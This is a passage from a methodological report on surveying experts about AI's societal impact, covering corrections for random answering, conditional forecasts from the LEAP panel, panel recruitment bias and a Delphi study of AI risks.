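The corrected figure, 1.2, describes only the people who did not answer at random. Nobody knows what the others would have said if they had tried. If they clicked carelessly but hold much the same views as everyone else, 1.2 is a fair estimate for the whole panel. If they answered randomly because they see no difference between the conditions, the uncorrected 1.6 is already the right average, and correcting it would remove a genuine opinion.

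### What carries over to expert panels

Experts probably click at random less often than the general public. In Atsusaka and Kim's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were 21 percentage points less likely to fail the community anchor than otherwise similar people in the lowest education group. Most AI researchers have postgraduate degrees, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more interested in the topic than paid panellists are in ranking identities. But some experts may still click at random, and the 30% figure may not apply to them.

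Guessing is the bigger worry, and an easy anchor question doesn't reveal it. A machine learning researcher will correctly rank a household below a city, then guess whether concentrated control is more destabilising than an arms race, and the formula will count that guess as a real answer.

A harder anchor question about AI helps only a little. Organisers could ask respondents to put the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT in order of release. This would suit the panel better than a question about towns, but respondents can know the history of AI without having a view on social stability. Organisers would also end up counting honest mistakes about dates as random answers.

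*The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) describes this second problem in surveys of athletes, which used a control statement about whether they were licensed or accredited. Between 12.7% and 19.7% got it wrong. A random answer to a two-option question is right half the time, so the share of athletes who answered randomly should be twice the error rate, or 25% to 39%. But that holds only if all the athletes knew whether they were licensed or accredited, and apparently some didn't.

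An anchor question that asks people to order the takeoff conditions from fastest to slowest could bias the main ranking, because people may repeat that order when asked which condition is most destabilising. The question does have a known answer, and it uses the same items as the main ranking.

The simplest way to deal with guessing is to let experts say they have no view, and to publish how many did. Organisers could also copy the economists and include an imaginary condition, but experts who discover the trick may not answer the next survey.

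The correction is also imprecise when the panel is small. Suppose 40 people had answered the takeoff questions above, about as many as gave impact judgements in the 2022 survey. If 28 of them answered the anchor correctly, a 95% interval for the share of real answers would run from about 54% to 84%. After including sampling error in the observed average, the corrected rank of fast takeoff could be anywhere from 1.0, the lowest possible value, to about 1.7. That range is wider than the 0.4 by which the correction moved the estimate. With 1,082 respondents, the interval would be about 1.1 to 1.3.

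The method also doesn't transfer directly to ratings, which is what the 2022 survey in effect collected. Organisers can shuffle four takeoff conditions, but shuffling the points on a scale from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease" would confuse respondents. Careless respondents may all choose the middle or all choose the left, so the analyst doesn't know what average to subtract.

### Checks before, during and after the survey

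Before the survey opens, organisers should test the main question and the anchor on a few people similar to the panel, and ask anyone who gets the anchor wrong to explain why. This is the quickest way to find out whether the scale is confusing or the "correct" answer is debatable. They should write next to every question what rank 1 means, keep each ranking to four or five items, and shorten the survey until people can finish it without rushing.

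The survey software should shuffle the items for each respondent, vary the order of the sections, and put the anchor before the main question for half the panel and after it for the rest. It should also save the order each person saw, because otherwise nobody can later tell a considered ranking from one made by clicking straight down the list. The organisers should monitor dropouts while the survey is running, so that if one version has many more than another, they can still send reminders.

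The first check after a survey is to count how many people clicked straight down the list. If everyone answers seriously and the order is shuffled, each click pattern should be equally common. In Atsusaka and Kim's survey, 8.8% of people clicked straight down on the identity question, about twice the expected 4.2%. With a large survey, researchers can run a chi-squared test on all the patterns, although Atsusaka warns that this becomes difficult with more than five or six items. Forty people are too few to test 24 patterns, but counting those who clicked straight down still works. Only one or two of the forty should do so by chance, and six or more would happen less than 1% of the time.

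Analysts should also compare each condition's average rank when it appeared near the top of the list with its average rank when it appeared near the bottom, and check the anchor for exact reversals.

A small panel can then try several plausible random shares instead of relying on one imprecise estimate. *Design-Based Methods for Ranking Questions*, the free software that Atsusaka and Kim wrote for the correction, lets users enter their own random share. In the takeoff example, the observed average of 1.6 becomes 1.5 if 10% of the answers are random, 1.4 if 20% are and 1.2 if 30% are. The random share can't be much more than 40%, because the corrected average would then fall below 1.

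## Asking for conditional forecasts of measurable outcomes

Removing random answers from a ranking doesn't show whether the remaining answers are right. If a panel ranks fast takeoff as the most destabilising condition, no later event can settle the matter, because nobody has said what "destabilising" would look like. A forecast of a measurable outcome can turn out plainly wrong, so some researchers ask for forecasts instead. They work in four steps:

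1. Describe two or more scenarios of AI progress.
2. Name an outcome that someone will measure.
3. Ask each expert to forecast the outcome in each scenario.
4. Compare the forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts for conditional forecasts of the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The question was part of Wave 9 of LEAP, the institute's recurring expert survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progress is slow to 2030 and $70 billion, or 52% more, if it is rapid. In 2032, researchers can compare at least one of the two forecasts with the FBI's figure for 2031.

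### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events, and about 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

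The panel's forecasts depend on three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make quick advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Does half of those that take a person a day | Does almost all of those that take five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
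| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory in the world |

The scenarios cover what AI can do, and a capability counts only if AI is about as cheap and reliable as a human professional. They don't specify how widely AI is adopted, so two experts who accept the rapid scenario can imagine different worlds, one where governments ban most uses of the technology and one where every company has adopted it.

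### What the panel expects under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 covered harms and Wave 10 covered benefits. Wave 10 ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest with published results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the Wave 10 forecasts. These are the experts' median forecasts from both waves.

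| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

A catastrophe here means the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

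The panel's forecasts without a scenario allow a rough check on the conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe is 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Both figures fall between the forecasts for slow and rapid progress, as they should. An expert who considered only those two scenarios would need to give rapid progress about a 24% chance to match the 2030 figure and a 25% chance to match the 2050 figure. Medians don't combine exactly like this, and the calculation ignores the moderate scenario, but badly incoherent forecasts would probably have failed the check.

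Because the forecasts are in ordinary units, readers can also weigh harms against benefits, which they couldn't do with average scores of 0.20 and 0.88. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million of the 8 billion people alive. Rapid progress raises its probability by 8 percentage points by 2100, an expected loss of at least 64 million lives. Saving 1.15 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 56 years to offset that loss. This comparison leaves out every other benefit, including the extra decade of life expectancy, so it doesn't show that rapid progress is bad overall.

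Life satisfaction is forecast to hardly change in any scenario. In 2025, the world average was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average. An expert could therefore call rapid progress harmful, beneficial or neutral depending on whether the question was about catastrophes, disease or life satisfaction.

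### Authoritarian government as a measure

The Wave 9 question closest to social stability was how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's (EIU) Democracy Index. Two currently are, China and Russia. Without a scenario, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. The institute describes an increase to four as two of today's eight largest democracies turning authoritarian.

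Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The size of rapid progress's effect is hard to judge from the published numbers because the forecast for rapid progress is compared with one that already allows for some chance of it. The gap between rapid and slow progress is probably larger.

The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) describes countries in both the top and bottom quarters of the index as "extremely stable". A country that moved from one group to the other could be stable before and after, and its scores wouldn't show how many people died in between. The EIU also finds that democracy in the United States has deteriorated since Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, so some forecasters may have been thinking about American politics as much as about AI.

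### How much of a change is due to AI?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, while Kilian asked his respondents for ten minutes.

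In the rapid-progress scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% without a scenario. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth in 2050, up from 71% in 2023. These are large changes, but the United States has seen similar growth and inequality before.

The most interesting forecast for anyone who wants to measure impact concerns labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62% in February 2026, and the median economist expected 55% in 2050 under rapid progress. AI isn't responsible for the whole fall, because the population is also ageing. Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario to estimate how far participation would fall anyway:

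- Fall under rapid progress: 62 − 55.0 = 7.0 percentage points
- Fall under slow progress: 62 − 59.2 = 2.8 percentage points
- Difference: 4.2 points, which is 60% of the total fall

They describe this share as "roughly half". 4.2 percentage points of 270 million adults is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs.

The subtraction is a sensible attempt to isolate AI's causal effect, but it works only if the two scenarios differ in nothing else that affects participation. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the scenarios probably do differ in other ways. The slow scenario also includes a good deal of AI. If its systems, which can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs, put some people out of work, those losses appear in both scenarios and the subtraction removes them.

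Government policy complicates the estimate further. The median economist thought that paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation by 2 percentage points in 2030, and some respondents thought such payments would become inevitable if progress was rapid. Economists who assumed this would have lowered their forecasts of participation under rapid progress. AI would still be the underlying cause, but some of the people counted as having lost jobs would have chosen to stop working. A government deciding how much to spend on retraining would need to count them separately.

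A simpler improvement would be to calculate the difference between each economist's two forecasts and report the median difference. Karger and colleagues instead subtracted one median from another, and the economist in the middle of one set of forecasts may not be in the middle of the other. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar to the per-person calculation in Wave 9, when it calculated AI's share of catastrophic risk for each respondent.

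### What the economists disagree about

A set of forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure, because the experts disagree, or both. Analysts can separate the two using the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' means

Murphy and colleagues found that uncertainty and disagreement each made up roughly half of the variation in LEAP's early forecasts. Karger and colleagues wanted to know what economists were disagreeing about. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". If so, economists would largely agree about the economy once they were told how capable AI would be.

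To test this, Karger and colleagues needed to know what each economist expected with and without rapid progress. For several questions, economists gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, once without assuming any scenario and once assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of three forecasts to get a mean and a variance. They combined these with each economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate.

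Write m for the economist's overall mean, r for the mean under rapid progress, s for the mean under slow or moderate progress, and p for the probability of rapid progress. Then:

m = p × r + (1 − p) × s

s = (m − p × r) / (1 − p)

For example, the typical economist expected participation in 2050 to be 58.3% overall and 55.0% under rapid progress, and gave rapid progress a 14% chance. This implies a forecast of (58.3 − 0.14 × 55.0) / 0.86 = 58.8% if progress is slow or moderate.

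A similar calculation for the variance can show that an economist's answers contradict each other. For example, an economist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects participation of 50% in that case and 58% overall must expect 61.4% if progress is not rapid. Uncertainty about which case will occur is enough to give the overall forecast a standard deviation of at least 5 points, so a standard deviation of only 1 point would contradict the other answers. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers failed this test, depending on the question and the date.

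With p, r and s for each economist, analysts can compare disagreement about the pace of AI (different values of p) with disagreement about its effects (different values of r and s). The table illustrates both kinds of disagreement with pairs of economists who agree on everything else. The probabilities in the first row are the 25th and 75th percentiles of economists' actual answers, but the 45% in the second row is invented.

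| What they disagree about | Economist A | Economist B | Gap between their overall forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 6.7% chance of rapid progress | 20% chance of rapid progress | 0.5 points |
| Effects | Rapid progress changes nothing (58.8%) | Rapid progress cuts participation to 45% | 1.9 points |

Disagreement about pace makes little difference in this example because most economists give rapid progress a similarly low probability. In their full analysis of the long-run economic outcomes, Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do, and less about how soon it would arrive.

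Two features of the survey probably exaggerate this result. The scenarios stop in 2030, but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists with identical views about economics may imagine very different AI progress in the intervening twenty years, and the analysis will treat this as a disagreement about effects. The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%, a much wider range than for rapid progress. If slow and moderate progress have different effects, the combined category hides some disagreement about pace.

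Cunningham may therefore be less wrong than the headline result suggests, but the economists' written explanations support Karger and colleagues. The economists mostly relied on things like historical growth rates, the decades companies took to benefit from electricity, and an ageing population. An economist can hold firm views on all of these without any opinion about AI in 2030. If Karger and colleagues are right, better forecasts of AI capabilities wouldn't bring the economists much closer together, and researchers have good reason to ask about impact separately.

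### An error in LEAP's scenario question

To turn conditional forecasts into an overall forecast, a researcher also needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first attempt to obtain these probabilities was flawed. The institute reported 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but that figure was a forecast of how the panel would vote in 2030.

Yarrow Bouchard, a forum user, noticed the problem. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the institute had mixed up:

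- How likely is rapid progress? The main text of the report implied that experts had answered this.
- How likely is it that the panel will choose "rapid"? A footnote described this question.
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? This was the real question.

An expert who reasons perfectly can give different answers when asked for the probability of an outcome and for the share of a panel that will choose it. In an example adapted from titotal, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, well above 23%.

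The problem is worse in the other direction, because nobody can recover the probability from the share. If b is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid, and c is the share that would choose it otherwise, then:

probability of rapid progress = (answer − c) / (b − c)

| b | c | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 70% | 20% | 6% |

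Probably few respondents did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenario descriptions, and it didn't repeat at the end what respondents should estimate. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, later admitted that he had misread it. Some experts presumably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others estimated the panel's vote, so the average of 23% mixes answers to different questions.

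The institute had corrected the wording of its report by early December 2025, but the correction can't repair the data. Ezra Karger, a co-author, defended asking about the panel because its votes can be counted, while people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. He also pointed out that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. Both points are fair. The best solution is titotal's suggestion to ask experts for their own probability and to add a separate, scorable question about the panel.

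The economic study had a milder version of the same problem. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities that added up to 100%, but each was the probability that a panel of experts would judge a scenario to be the best match. If an economist expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, an answer of 14% for rapid progress would correspond to a belief of only 5%. Most economists probably ignored possible panel errors and gave their own view, in which case the 14% is their estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

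This matters to anyone who wants to know how worried to be overall, but it doesn't affect the forecasts for catastrophes, cybercrime or life expectancy under each scenario, because respondents had to assume that the scenario was true.

### Scenarios that never happen

Only forecasts for the scenario that occurs can be tested, so the institute may not be able to score either side of LEAP's main comparisons. The published results of Waves 9 and 10 mostly compare slow with rapid progress, but economists thought moderate progress was the most likely, giving it an average probability of 47%. If progress is moderate, the institute won't be able to test either the 2% or the 10% forecast for a catastrophe by 2100.

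Some evidence may arrive sooner. For 2026, the median expert forecast cybercrime losses of $25 billion under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress. The FBI should publish the actual figure in 2027, although nobody will know which scenario applies until the end of 2030. If losses reach $60 billion, the panel will have misjudged cybercrime in either scenario, but we would learn little from a figure between the two forecasts, such as $28 billion.

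The scenarios also combine many conditions. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at research, software and clerical work, writes prize-worthy books and controls excellent robots, all by 2030. A forecaster who expects more authoritarian governments may be worried mainly about software that can read everyone's messages, and the robots may be irrelevant. The forecast doesn't show which capability matters, so a government can't use it to decide which one to regulate.

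The scenarios are even less useful for the question of concentrated control, because they leave respondents to assume who has the AI. A respondent who pictures a single laboratory with a long lead might give a much higher chance of authoritarian rule than one who pictures ten competing companies. Organisers could ask about both situations by splitting the rapid scenario into two versions, one where a single company has the most capable systems and one where five companies are at about the same level. Each split doubles the number of forecasts, so a survey could include only a few splits.

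### How forecasts about AI have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions, including some Todd made as a member of LEAP. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different group, 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

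| Prediction | Median or individual forecast | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
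| Cybench, a test of hacking skills, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| Americans who name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | about 0.6% | Epoch AI |

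The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. LEAP's median expert later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. Todd reports that OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

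Even forecasts for the next few months were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a Wave 8 question about the longest software tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

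### From capabilities to society

The record is a reason to put more weight on rapid progress than the experts did. The panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If those were the only two scenarios, raising the probability of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 2% to 4%. The panel's 1% and 5% figures remain untested, however, and experts who underestimate AI capabilities may underestimate, overestimate or correctly judge their effects.

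The few social and economic forecasts that can already be checked erred in different directions. The AI Digest forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025, but they overestimated by more than a factor of three how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem, and they underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half. Raising their social and economic forecasts to correct for "underestimating AI" would have improved the revenue forecast but worsened the one about public concern. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on real-world effects than on benchmarks, and good data on the stability of societies is scarcer still.

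Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, as Todd notes. But this is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who assumed the economy would carry on as usual would have made the same forecast. It is also weak evidence about the economists' long-run view, since both sides of that argument expected little to happen by 2026.

Organisers can build a more useful record by adding questions about social outcomes with short deadlines, such as the number of strikes over automation next year or the share of people who trust their national government. Success on those questions wouldn't prove that someone can forecast the aftermath of a fast takeoff, but it would be more relevant than success on a mathematics test.

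AI systems may soon make conditional forecasts much cheaper to collect. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. It lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, such as estimating how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If AI systems prove good at these questions, organisers could ask about hundreds of combinations of speed and control instead of three scenarios.

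## Choosing the experts and letting them revise their answers

No single profession can answer the earlier question about takeoff speed and political violence. A machine learning researcher may know what AI systems that outperform every human expert could do, but not how often mass unemployment has led to violence. Scholars of civil wars know that history but may know little about AI. Economists know how fast companies replace workers, and governance specialists know what a government can achieve with a year's warning.

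Organisers could split the question so that each group answers only its own part. Suppose economists see a 40% chance that unemployment passes 20% after a fast takeoff. Conflict researchers see a 10% chance of serious violence if that happens and 2% if it doesn't. Then:

P(violence | fast takeoff) = 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.052

Combining the two parts is the weak point, because the conflict researchers' 10% would come from past recessions, when people could expect their jobs to return and governments could not use AI to monitor them. The alternative is to ask every expert the whole question and let them learn from one another before settling on an answer. With either method, the result depends on who is on the panel.

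### Who answers and who declines

Most AI researchers don't respond to surveys. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a May 2024 survey that paid respondents about $50 each, yet only 6.2% of the researchers invited took part. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and about 10% responded.

A low response rate does no harm if the people who decline think like the people who answer. The trouble is that organisers rarely know. Write r for the response rate:

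share of everyone invited = r × (share of respondents) + (1 − r) × (share of non-respondents)

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. With a response rate of 10%, the figure for everyone invited could be anywhere from 8% to 98%, depending on how those who didn't respond would have answered. Neither extreme is likely, but the answers alone are not enough to rule them out.

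Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what their non-respondents thought. One keynote speaker had already told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random, urged them by personal email to respond, and got three replies. The replies did not suggest that sceptics about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had been less likely to respond, but three are too few to support a conclusion. These three may also have had more in common with the original respondents than with the 25 who still did not reply.

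It is easier to avoid recruiting a skewed sample in the first place. The invitations for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* said only that the survey was about AI, so researchers with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to accept. Kilian, by contrast, advertised a survey about AI risk on forums for people worried about it.

### How AI experts divide

Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters of belief. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. The rest saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. These are the average answers to four of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

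| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

With differences this large, organisers can change a panel's verdict just by changing whom they recruit. A panel of 90% academics and 10% safety researchers would average 3.10 on the first statement, barely agreeing with it. An evenly split panel would average 2.42 and so disagree.

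The figures for safety researchers are shaky, however. The published averages for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers were also recruited through one programme, the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow too, so they may think alike partly because they spent a summer together.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn a bad system off, compared with 41% of the others.

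The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Each respondent also read one of four short passages, two of which were warnings about AI, and opinions barely changed whichever one they read. A few pages can't replace years of reading, but this result doesn't support the theory.

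A much larger group of AI researchers gave different answers again. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, analysed 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Malicious use came up in 10.6% of them, power concentration in 3.9% and existential risk in 3.4%. By comparison, 23.5% of the AI risk specialists on Saeri and colleagues' panel put power centralisation among their top three concerns.

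The two percentages aren't directly comparable. The specialists picked three risks from a list of 24, so random picking would have given each risk 12.5%. Answers to an open question also reflect what comes to mind first, so a researcher who mentions misinformation may still think concentrated power would do more damage. But the two groups clearly differ as well, and anyone who writes that "experts fear concentrated power" should specify which experts.

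### What scattered answers mean

Kilian and colleagues grouped their respondents by how much they said they knew. "Basic" meant knowing the fundamentals, "intermediate" meant being knowledgeable about AI risk or governance, and "expert" meant also working in the field. People with basic knowledge gave widely scattered scores, while the other two groups' scores were closer to the average and to each other. Kilian and colleagues think newcomers are drawn to extreme answers and become more moderate with experience.

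At least three other explanations also fit. Newcomers may have guessed or clicked carelessly, which would also scatter their answers. They may have misread a confusing scale more often. And because respondents rated their own knowledge at the end, people who had struggled with the questions may have rated themselves as beginners.

The experts' consistency also has two possible sources. They may be seeing the same facts, or they may have absorbed the same arguments from the same few books and forums. In the second case their agreement is not evidence that they are right. For a quantity with a true value, the typical error of a group's average depends on both the error its members share and the spread of their individual answers:

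(typical error)² = (shared error)² + (spread)² / n

Suppose the true chance of some event is 40%. Twenty experts share a bias of 20 points too high, and their answers have a spread of 10 points. Twenty newcomers have no shared bias, but their answers have a spread of 30 points. The experts' average will typically be wrong by √(400 + 100/20), or about 20 points, and the newcomers' average by √(900/20), or about 7. Real newcomers read the same headlines, so they would share some errors too. But the example shows why organisers shouldn't discard answers just because they are scattered, or trust a panel just because its members agree.

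### Where AI is developed first

The 2022 survey asked about the impact of HLMI arriving first in each of three regions. On Kilian and colleagues' scale, where a higher score means more damage to stability and security, the United States and Western Europe averaged 0.20, Africa and Latin America 0.53, and Asia-Pacific 0.66. The 0.46 gap between the West and Asia-Pacific is larger than the 0.35 gap between decentralised and centralised AI. If the scores are taken at face value, respondents thought that where HLMI arrived first mattered more than how widely the technology spread.

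The regions follow alliances more than geography. Kilian and colleagues counted Japan and Australia as Western, and put Russia and the Middle East in Asia-Pacific. Respondents therefore compared the United States and its close allies with a group that includes China, Russia and Iran, but also India and Indonesia.

The respondents' expertise could explain the result. The organisations that took part included OpenAI and DeepMind, and in 2022 much of the world's AI safety research took place in Western laboratories. Respondents may have known of a real difference in how carefully developers worked, but they would also have been judging their own employers.

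Shared assumptions could produce the same scores. Many discussions of AI risk feature a secretive rival state in an arms race, and respondents who had that story in mind would rate Asia-Pacific as dangerous regardless of what they knew about its laboratories.

A third possibility is that the scores reflect a national viewpoint. The researchers worked at a university for US intelligence staff, approached defence and intelligence analysts, and ended up with a mostly Western sample. They asked about "society and security" without saying whose. An American who took this to mean American security could reasonably give both scores, and a Chinese analyst could just as reasonably reverse them.

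The published averages can't be used to separate these explanations, because they aren't broken down by nationality or by what respondents imagined. In a new survey, researchers could recruit in China and India as well as the West, and ask about world stability and the respondent's own country in separate questions. They could also describe a developer's safety rules and secrecy in detail, then randomly vary only the country. If a gap still remained, it would show that respondents cared about the country itself.

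### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, people with different knowledge can learn from one another without meeting. The organisers collect answers and reasons, show everybody an anonymous summary, and ask the same questions again. Anonymity stops a famous professor's opinion from carrying more weight than its reasons justify, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. Some disagreements disappear when experts discover they had read a question differently.

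Experts' answers usually move closer together when they revise them. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts*, asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000, but by the fifth round the highest was only about twice the lowest. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the study doesn't show whether the estimates converged on it.

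### The study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published it in June 2026. To qualify, participants needed two years of work on AI risk or governance, or three substantial research contributions. The team could track invitations for only two of its four recruitment channels. It invited 826 people through those two, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Many of the other participants presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks.

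The 272 experts came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were in Europe or North America. Only two were in Africa and three in Latin America. Nine worked at frontier AI companies. The list of 24 risks on which they could claim expertise doesn't include civil conflict or revolution, so the panel was better suited to judging AI risks than the stability of societies.

Saeri and colleagues' experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when choosing their top concerns. This may skew the ratings, since people often study a danger because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be especially concerned about their own specialities, although overreliance ranked much lower in the specialists' severity ratings than among everyone's top concerns. *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll of 53 specialists on research priorities in AI reliability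 and security, also steered people towards questions in their own areas. Because the answers were anonymous, its organisers could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields.

#### The severity rubric

Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over five years. A rubric described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
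|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

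They did this once for business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
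| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Competition between AI developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 71 |

Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five were still above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

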